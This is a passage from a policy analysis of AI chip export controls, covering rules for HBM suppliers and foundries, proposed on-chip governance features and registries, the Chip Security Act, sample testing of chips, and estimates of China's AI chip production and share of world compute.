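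BIS already requires some of the paperwork for this. Exporters must identify 3A090.c items on their invoices, and US export filings have a separate code for shipments under the licence exception, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) explains. But those filings cover only goods leaving the United States, and most HBM ships from South Korea. BIS could ask the three makers for a quarterly list of stacks by customer and packaging site. This would add twelve reports a year, far fewer than BIS already expects from foundries. Packagers would also have to report how many stacks they used for each designer, so that BIS could compare the two sets of reports.

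### What a memory maker knows about its customers

A rule that binds three companies covers almost all HBM made outside China, and each company can stop a shipment before it reaches the packager. But these suppliers have less information for deciding which customers to refuse. A standard stack fits many processors, so the supplier learns little from an order about the processor's speed, transistor count or end user.

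High-bandwidth memory makers know their largest customers well. They spend months testing each new generation of memory with Nvidia or AMD before selling it in volume. HBM4 should bring them closer still, because some designers are ordering custom base dies, a change that SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* calls revolutionary. A custom base die ties the stack to one designer's processor, which would make it harder to reuse elsewhere. But BIS worries least about these customers. Older, standard stacks sold through distributors are more likely to be diverted, and the maker may know only the distributor, not the final buyer.

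A memory maker could learn more by applying the conditions of the licence exception to all its sales. It would sell only to the designer of the finished package, ship only to a named packaging site and ask for a count afterwards. BIS could enforce this without understanding the processor. Small designers would find it inconvenient, since distributors exist partly because large manufacturers don't want to handle small orders.

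### AI chips without HBM

Designers can avoid the control by using other memory. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were turning to graphics memory and to designs with several smaller dies to reduce their reliance on HBM.

Graphics memory costs less than HBM but is slower. Matching an H200's bandwidth would take 38 GDDR7 chips, but processors rarely have room for more than 16 along their edges. Sixteen would deliver about 2,000 GB/s, less than half the H200's bandwidth. That's enough to run many models well, especially if the operator divides a large model between several processors.

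Another option is to keep the model in SRAM, which is memory on the processor die. SRAM is faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first processor had 230 megabytes of it, so the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would need more than 300 processors. A company with plenty of dies and little HBM might accept that, but Chinese companies are short of advanced dies as well.

These substitutes are better suited to running models than to training them, so the control mainly restricts training. If designers build more processors only for running finished models, the control will miss a growing number of chips.

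## Using suppliers to require governance features in every chip

US rules already make chip suppliers refuse certain customers. Another kind of rule would make them refuse any AI chip that lacks a governance feature, a function built into the chip that lets a regulator check or enforce rules on its use. As of early December 2026, no US rule appears to require this. The November 2026 foundry rule changed which designers can clear a chip but did not change what the chip has to contain.

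A foundry can refuse customers, but once it has delivered chips to an honest designer, it has no influence over who buys, rents or steals them. A governance feature could help because it stays in the chip wherever it goes. But to enforce a rule requiring one, a foundry would have to judge whether part of a design works, which is harder than measuring a die or checking who owns a company.

### What researchers have asked factories to do

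Under the best-known proposals, factories would mostly identify and count chips. In a 2023 paper on verifying rules for large training runs, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check the snapshots later. A developer could evade these checks by secretly training a model on unrecorded chips, so Shavit also wanted inspectors to monitor the supply chain.

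*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Shavit's paper among earlier work on a chip registry. In the 2025 paper's version, owners and data centre operators register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and every sale updates the entry. The paper rates this as achievable within a year. But owners could hide chips by not registering them, so the regulator would need an independent count to compare with the entries.

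*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip when it is made, under a cryptographic identifier built into the hardware or linked to the firmware (the basic software that starts and controls a chip). A central database would record owners, transfers and declared uses, and customs officers could seize unregistered chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would track each chip until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. It considers such a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nm in 2023.

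Other proposals concern what the chip itself does. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a licence stored on the chip, which a regulator would renew periodically and the chip's producer would administer. A chip without a valid licence could stop working. They warn that remote controls could create serious security risks, and suggest limiting such controls to cases where the potential harm is extremely high. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers less drastic functions, such as reporting a chip's location or proving how large a computation was without revealing its contents.

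Aarne, Fist and Withers, in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would rely mainly on designers to add such features. They suggested that the US government reward companies with easier access to export markets. A group of 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, proposes a separate processor that monitors how the AI chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could add such a device to existing chips, or companies could fit it when they ship chips to data centres. In either case the foundry wouldn't need to do anything.

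Requiring foundries to reject designs that lack a feature is a further, more intrusive step. The US bill closest to becoming law specifically avoids this requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. The original text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

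The bill is now likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senate Banking chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders had already agreed to include three export control bills, and Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress hadn't published the final text by 4 December, so the details could still change.

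The most recent detailed version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House defence bill in June. It covers chips for AI data centres, and leaves out ordinary central processors and network switches. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exports, which could be:

- periodic audits at the place where the customer is supposed to keep the chips;
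- periodic statements from a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it still controls all of them;
- a location check in which the chip answers messages from a trusted server;
- another method that Commerce finds convincing.

A company could therefore comply without adding anything to its chips. The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to a company that only fabricates chips, or to any chip in the United States. TSMC would have no duty to check Nvidia's designs for a security mechanism. Intel would have duties for the AI chips it exports because it designs them, whether it makes them itself or hires TSMC.

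These clauses limit what the Act orders Commerce to do, but they don't remove its existing powers under export control law. The Act could also still require factories to provide information. Commerce may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and user, and may demand the information it needs from anyone involved in making or selling an exported chip. TSMC might therefore have to supply identifiers for the chips it makes, though it wouldn't have to inspect them.

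Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, since a partial record would do little to help find missing chips. Rehman also points out that inspectors who announce regular visits give owners time to move chips, and that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

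Companies disagree about whether location checks are ready. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" but had never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the CAIS Action Fund, another supporter, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

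A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. The chip can't fake a shorter delay, but a smuggler who copies its secret key can leave another device in Singapore to answer in its place. How well the chip protects its key therefore matters more than how accurate the timing is.

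If new software can add a governance feature to an existing chip, a foundry has nothing to inspect. A foundry requirement makes more sense for features that need their own circuits, or for small designers that a regulator can't easily find or punish.

### How a feature requirement could work at the factory

Suppose a Taiwanese start-up wants TSMC to make an AI processor fast enough for category 3A090.a. A rule requires the processor to contain a security block, a small circuit that lets it run at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. Existing industry practice and the proposals above could be combined into this sequence:

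| Step | What industry already does | What the rule would add | Origin of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the block | Independent labs certify security circuits for bank cards and passports | A certificate that the block enforces the licence | Hypothetical |
| Check a certificate at tape-out | Foundries reject files that break manufacturing rules | Rejecting files without a certificate | Hypothetical |
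| Compare layouts | Software finds differences between two layouts | A match with the certified block | Hypothetical |
| Write an identity and keys to each die | Many chips get serial numbers and keys during testing | A compulsory identity for every AI die | Proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Release packaging and memory | Packagers track good dies on each wafer | Refusing unregistered dies | Hypothetical |
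| Report to a registry | Manufacturers keep serial numbers for warranties and returns | A government or international database | Proposed in several papers |

"Hypothetical" marks an extension of ordinary practice, not a claim that nobody has suggested it.

A certifier would have to approve a finished layout, which limits how designers could use the block. Designers often buy circuits as source code, and Caliptra, an open security block from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also comes as source code. Designers' software produces a different layout from the code each time, so a foundry couldn't compare two versions shape by shape. The certifier would need to issue a fixed layout for each process node, and a designer moving from 5 nm to 3 nm would need a new one.

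At tape-out, the start-up would submit its design file with a signed certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the approved layout. TSMC would find the block in the file and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the certificate. This would intrude less than counting transistors or working out the chip's speed, because TSMC would examine only one small area and already know what should be there. Foundries similarly read identification tags in design files to calculate royalties for vendors of ready-made circuits.

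It may be simpler for TSMC to insert the security block itself, from its own approved copy. Some circuit vendors already rely on foundries in this way, giving designers only an outline of a block and having the foundry insert the real layout at tape-out. With this method, TSMC wouldn't need to compare anything, and the start-up would have fewer chances to alter the block.

After manufacture, the tester would give each working die a permanent identity. The die could generate a secret key internally and release only the matching public key, so that a dishonest tester could not steal the secret one. Nvidia already gives every H100 its own key, which the processor uses to prove that it is genuine. Academic researchers in the early 2000s worked on "hardware metering", which locks each chip until its designer activates it, so that the foundry cannot secretly sell extra copies. A governance rule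 could use the same method and involve a regulator in activation.

The packager would read each die's identity and assemble only registered dies. Memory makers ship in bulk and don't know which stack will go with which die, so they couldn't check stacks individually, but they could limit how many they ship. For 70,000 registered dies that need six stacks each, a memory maker could release 420,000 stacks plus a few per cent for breakages. A chip with ordinary graphics memory would avoid this limit but still need a packager.

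The finished processor's serial number would then go to the registry, along with the identities of the dies inside it. The database wouldn't need to be especially large. Memory shipments suggest at most about 20 million large AI processors a year, while the car industry assigns unique identification numbers to about 90 million new vehicles a year. Keeping the entries accurate after several resales would be much harder than creating them.

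Processors with many small dies, such as AMD's MI300X, don't fit this sequence well, because no single die looks like a controlled chip. Requiring a security block on every small die would affect harmless products too, so the packager would have to check that the complete processor contains at least one block and that this block controls the other dies. The packager probably can't tell from an assembly drawing whether the block controls the other dies.

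These requirements would take years to affect the chips in use. A designer needs many months to add and test a new block, and the millions of AI processors already in data centres wouldn't have one. A regulator that wanted faster results would have to use software or add-on devices such as FlexHEG.

### Why a matching layout isn't enough

TSMC could find that the layout of the security block in a design matches the original exactly, even though the block does nothing. In the example, the block sends a signal that allows the processor to run at full speed. The designer could connect the processor's input to a permanent "yes" and leave the block's output unconnected. The designer could also leave the block without power, or design the processor to ignore the block after receiving a secret command.

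TSMC could trace the wires leaving the block, but it would also have to understand the circuits they lead to, and its contract may forbid that analysis. A better defence is to make the processor depend on the block, for example by having the block decrypt the firmware at each startup. Cutting off the block would then leave the processor unusable. The designer could still add a hidden way to load other firmware, so the certifier would have to examine everything involved in starting the chip, which extends well beyond the block and, in some designs, includes much of the processor.

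A governance feature can also fail because of faulty firmware, which a foundry would not detect even by checking every die. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards intended for gamers. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on most of the affected cards.

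A flaw in permanent code can be worse. In 2018 researchers published a way to take over Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console, through an error in its start-up code. That code is part of the silicon, so Nvidia couldn't repair the processors it had already sold. If every AI chip in the world contained the same security block, one such error could affect them all. Allowing several competing blocks would limit the damage but would require certifying more designs.

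Foreign buyers may also distrust the block even if it works perfectly. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Letting anyone inspect the block's design would reduce some of this suspicion, but a buyer in China would still have little reason to accept a block that the US government controls. A block under international control might be easier to accept as part of a treaty.

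### Testing finished chips

Testing finished processors avoids many of these problems, because the tester only has to check whether the feature works. In the licence example, a lab could start a processor without a licence and measure its speed. If the designer had disconnected the block, every processor in the batch would run too fast, so testing one would expose the problem.

Larger samples help when only some of the chips are bad, for example because a factory worker skips a step for a favoured customer. Suppose a lab picks *n* chips at random from a large batch in which a fraction *p* lack a working feature. If the test always recognises a bad chip, the probability of missing all of them is:

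probability of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the lab needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 99% chance, 0.01 replaces 0.05. This gives the following samples:

| Share of chips without a working feature | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The batch size hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. In a batch of 100,000 processors, a sample of 299 is only 0.3% of the total, but it has a 95% chance of exposing at least one bad processor if 1,000 are bad. If only 100 are bad, the chance falls to about 26%. That may be acceptable, since 100 processors are useful to a research group but far too few to train a leading model. If the test detects only 80% of bad processors, the lab needs to sample 373 rather than 299 to keep the 95% chance when 1%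 of the batch is bad.

The lab has to choose the samples itself, from the complete batch. A manufacturer that selects them can hand over 299 good processors, and one that hides part of its output can keep the bad ones out of the batch. The registry would help here, because the lab could choose serial numbers from it at random and ask for those processors. A test that only runs the processor doesn't damage it, so the manufacturer could sell the samples afterwards.

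Testing a larger sample of chips does not help if a hidden trigger makes them behave differently outside the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, so testing more cars in the same way would have produced more passes. The deception emerged after researchers measured emissions on the road. An AI processor could likewise operate within its licence until it receives a secret command. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing if they also tested processors taken from working data centres, with the software their owners use. They could also take a few apart, but finding a small malicious circuit among 80 billion transistors is slow and uncertain.

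Sampling therefore works best against careless or opportunistic cheating and worst against a designer who planned the evasion from the start. A foundry can help a little with planned evasion by keeping the design file for investigators to examine if they become suspicious later.

### What an export licence can require

BIS already requires sample testing in its January 2026 rule for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors. An exporter that wants BIS to consider its application to sell them in China case by case must have an independent US lab review every shipment in the United States before export. The lab may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, but the rule doesn't set a sample size.

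The lab confirms that the processor's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated. It can't have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The exporter pays for the test, which gives the lab some reason to please its customer. A lab that already has the processor running could also check a location feature or an on-chip licence for little extra cost.

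Several other conditions have nothing to do with the chip's technical features. The exporter must certify that:

- US customers won't wait longer for any of its advanced chips because of the exports;
- making the chips for China won't divert foundry capacity from chips of a similar or newer node for US users;
- exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
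- the buyer screens its own customers and protects the chips physically.

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could export up to 200,000. That condition is easy to check from sales records. The condition on foundry capacity is much less clear. TSMC's 5 nm lines are full, so almost any wafer for China uses capacity that another customer might want. TSMC knows which customers are waiting, but the rule requires the exporter to certify that the capacity condition is met and doesn't require a statement from TSMC. A signed statement from TSMC would be better evidence, provided it could describe its order book without revealing customers' plans.

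BIS based the H200 rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences and take other steps needed to carry out the law. If a licence can depend on a company's US deliveries and its supplier's spare capacity, it could probably also depend on whether the chip has a governance feature. BIS issued the H200 rule as a final rule without first asking for public comments, so it could add such a condition quickly.

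A licence condition affects only exports that need a licence, and a chip for an ordinary data centre in Taiwan or Germany usually doesn't need one. To reach more chips, BIS could require licences for all 3A090.a chips abroad and exempt those with an approved feature. But the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which suggests that a second attempt would meet considerable resistance. Huizenga's text instead asks Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

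BIS could also write the requirement into the foundry rule. A foundry would presume that a large AI die needed a licence unless the design contained a certified block. This would cover designers who never apply for licences. It would also use the power over foreign factories that BIS already relies on when it makes TSMC refuse customers.

### Chips made and used in the United States

Export law covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It does not cover a sale from an Ohio factory to a Texas data centre. A finished processor shipped from Taiwan to Texas is an import, so it also seems to fall outside BIS's licensing power, although an earlier transfer between companies in Taiwan could fall within it.

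Production in the United States will widen this gap. TSMC has made wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona since 2025. If a company sends those wafers to Taiwan for packaging, they are exports and BIS can set conditions. Amkor plans to start production at a large packaging plant in Arizona in 2028, and a processor packaged there could go to an American data centre without being exported.

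Other laws offer only partial substitutes. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and President Trump used it in January 2026 to put a 25% tariff on certain AI chips. Using it to require a security block would be new, and the law wouldn't cover chips made in Arizona. The Defense Production Act helps the government collect information from companies and put its own orders first, but doesn't clearly allow it to decide what a commercial chip contains. Federal agencies can demand features in the chips they buy, but those are a small part of the market.

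A requirement for every chip would therefore probably need a new act of Congress. Other industries have good precedents. Cars sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, and many electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before anyone can import or sell them. A similar law for AI processors could require certification before sale and make foundries and packagers responsible for uncertified chips. Huizenga's text would not do this, because it places no requirements on chips in the United States.

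An export requirement might still affect many domestic chips. A set of masks for a leading-edge processor costs tens of millions of dollars, so Nvidia has good reason to sell the same silicon everywhere. The chips it sells in America would then also contain the security block, though Nvidia could switch it off. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design processors largely for their own data centres and could more easily leave the block out of those they keep in the United States. But Congress could regulate these large, well-known companies directly, without asking a foundry to inspect their designs.

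## AI chips made without these suppliers

BIS can make TSMC or Samsung refuse a customer because both need American machines and American buyers. It has much less power over SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC also uses US tools, so on paper US rules cover many of its AI chips too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere could break US law, but that won't make SMIC turn Huawei away.

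Huawei is by far the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Its processors will probably make up about 2.5% of the AI computing power produced worldwide in 2026, and much of that still depends on foreign parts.

### SMIC's dies

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses for its newest nodes, so it prints its finest layers with older machines in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and risks misplacing the pattern. SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin processors. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of about 5 nm until at least the end of the decade.

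No reliable figure for SMIC's yield on AI dies is public, but a simple model shows why large dies are a problem. If defects fall at random across the wafer, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, larger dies would do much worse:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
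|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 die | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C die | 665 | 18% | 14 |

Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer if it reduced the die from 665 to 400 square millimetres. Real yields are probably higher because Huawei can switch off faulty cores.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, with two dies each. If 80% of the dies survive packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good ones. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes roughly 4,500 wafers a month. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at half that yield, the Ascend 950 would need less than a fifth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei is also building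 its own factories and works with SMIC on process technology.

Other Chinese designers have a harder time getting wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Phone processors also use this capacity, and 50 million like the one in the table would take about 13,000 wafers a month. Across all its factories, SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Waits will probably get longer now that TSMC and Samsung have halted orders from Chinese designers.

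### Packaging and memory

Chinese packagers are in a better position than Chinese foundries. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and an interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's. Epoch AI finds that US controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding dies. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

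TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* is less optimistic, describing China's access to CoWoS packaging as severely constrained. That is certainly true of access to TSMC's own lines. Better packaging would save the 910Cs that fail during packaging, but it wouldn't relieve a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

HBM is the tightest limit on making AI chips without these suppliers. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, gets working parts from only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E production, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites these figures from a Reuters report of 28 October, which said CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* says CXMT has begun making small quantities.

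In testing, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. This could be a problem for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM. Its four stacks have to deliver a total of 4,000 GB/s, or 1,000 GB/s each, while standard HBM3 delivers 819 GB/s per stack.

Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will provide enough HBM for about 240,000 of these processors in 2026. That estimate now looks too high, because it relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of the year, whereas Reuters described CXMT as about to begin limited production. Huawei designed the more common Ascend 950PR to work without HBM, which also suggests that Huawei didn't expect to get enough.

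### How many AI chips China makes

Published estimates differ partly because they count different things. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure for 2025, 200,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) suggests that this figure may include only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. The paper compares several analysts' figures and settles on about 800,000 Ascends, giving most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed.

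Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards in China in 2025, including 812,000 from Huawei, according to IDC data reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million high-end Chinese accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many of the cards that IDC counts.

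McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, takes the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, assumes further growth, and doubles the result for an aggressive case. Epoch AI instead works out how many processors each source of memory could support:

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
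| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800. An Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, so it counts as about half an H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

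These methods give the following totals:

| Source | What it counts | Year | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Possibly only fully Chinese-made chips | 2025 | 200,000 |
| You and colleagues | Ascends | 2025 | 800,000 |
| IDC | All Chinese vendors' cards | 2025 | 1.65 million |
| McGuire | Huawei AI chips | 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in the aggressive case |
| Epoch AI | Ascends | 2026 | 1.5 million |
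| DIGITIMES | High-end Chinese accelerators | 2026 | 2.12 million |

Shipments so far suggest that McGuire's middle case is too low. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That is a lot, but it is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report on the company's expectations.

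### China's share of world computing power

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be a little under 4% of that. Nvidia made 65.5% of the computing power sold by five large vendors in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If that proportion holds, the world will make about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's share will be 2.5%.

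Including other Chinese designers raises the total. If Huawei accounts for 80% of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the Chinese share is about 3%. If Huawei accounts for only half, which is closer to its share of the cards, the Chinese share is about 5%. The higher figure includes some chips that TSMC and Samsung made before the November halt.

Chips made without foreign dies or HBM provide much less of this computing power. Without the 910Cs and the processors with smuggled memory, Huawei's total falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of world output. If CXMT's memory arrives too late for 2026, that share falls to about 1.1%. DIGITIMES puts Chinese vendors' share of the world market much higher, at 13%, because it counts chips rather than computing power, and a typical Nvidia chip does several times as much work as a typical Chinese one.

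Better yields would increase Huawei's share, but less than one might expect. In the table below, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM corresponds to a CXMT yield of 25%, and everything else is held constant except where noted.

| Change | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 2.5% |
| CXMT's yield doubles to 50% | 1.0 million | 2.8% |
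| CXMT's yield reaches SK Hynix's 70% | 1.1 million | 3.1% |
| SMIC's yield doubles, but memory supply doesn't change | 880,000 | 2.5% |
| SMIC's yield doubles, and Huawei finds ordinary memory for twice as many 950PRs | 1.26 million | 3.5% |
| CXMT reaches 70% and Huawei doubles the 950PR | 1.48 million | 4.1% |

Over several years, the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM matters more than its yield. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei gains little computing speed from the narrower gap, because by 2028 Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Its output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured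 by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running a finished model.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030 in an optimistic case with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Nvidia will probably have grown a lot by then too, but that would still be a very large amount of computing power outside the foundry rules.

### Chips already sold

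A foundry can't take back a processor or change its circuits once a customer has it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024.

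This stock matters most for a rule that requires a governance feature in new chips. If the world makes 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it will have about 55 million at the end of the year. If the rule starts in January 2027 and production stays at 35 million a year, 39% of the world's AI computing power would have the feature after one year and 56% after two. Production is likely to grow, which would make the share rise faster, but the old chips would keep working. A designer could release new firmware for them, though an owner who wanted to avoid the rule could refuse to install it.

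New sales to China also add to the stock. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would be more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for the year.

### Designs that avoid the controlled parts

The Ascend 950PR is the most important design that avoids HBM, since it accounts for half of Huawei's expected units. Its memory delivers 1,600 GB/s, half the bandwidth of the 910C. The chip takes 44 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model once, compared with 15 for an H200. Huawei therefore intends it mainly for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answers.

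A designer can also split the work between many small chips. Huawei's current system links 384 processors, and the company plans one with 8,192 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI points out that this many chips can't all exchange data at full speed, so performance depends heavily on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

Older nodes are another option, since TSMC still takes simple 28 nm orders from Chinese designers, as The Straits Times reported. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm processor, shows what they would give up. Common estimates put the maximum density at about 15 million transistors per square millimetre for 28 nm and 91 million for 7 nm. TSMC's own comparisons of successive nodes imply that a 28 nm chip uses roughly six to nine times as much energy for the same work. If those ratios applied to the whole chip, an A100 rebuilt at 28 nm would look like this:

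| | A100 at 7 nm | Same circuits at 28 nm |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 5,000 | About 5,000 |
| Silicon area | 826 mm² | About 5,000 mm² |
| Full-size dies | 1 | 6 |
| Power | 400 watts | 2,400 to 3,600 watts |

The silicon would be fairly cheap. At around $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer and $10,000 for a 7 nm one, the six 28 nm dies would cost about $290 before losses, compared with $160 for the single 7 nm die. Electricity is the larger problem. A million H100-equivalents at 28 nm would need about 19 million dies and 8 to 11 gigawatts, while a million real H100s use 0.7 gigawatts. China could generate that much power, but connecting 19 million chips with slow memory would be a huge job. SMIC's 7 nm line is a much better choice for anyone who can get capacity on it.

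A specialised chip can narrow the energy gap. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm processor from 2015, did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 75 watts, about four fifths of the A100's efficiency at the same bit length. But it did only simple integer arithmetic, could not train models, and had less than 1% of the H200's memory bandwidth. Chips like this could run small models cheaply, but a rule aimed at large training runs probably does not need to cover them.

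### Does refusing China speed up replacement?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025 and argued they had given Chinese competitors more motivation and government support. Later sales figures support part of his argument. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Caixin Global's *China's AI chipmakers are turning self-reliance into sales* (2026) attributes growth at Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads to US controls and rapid adoption of AI. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

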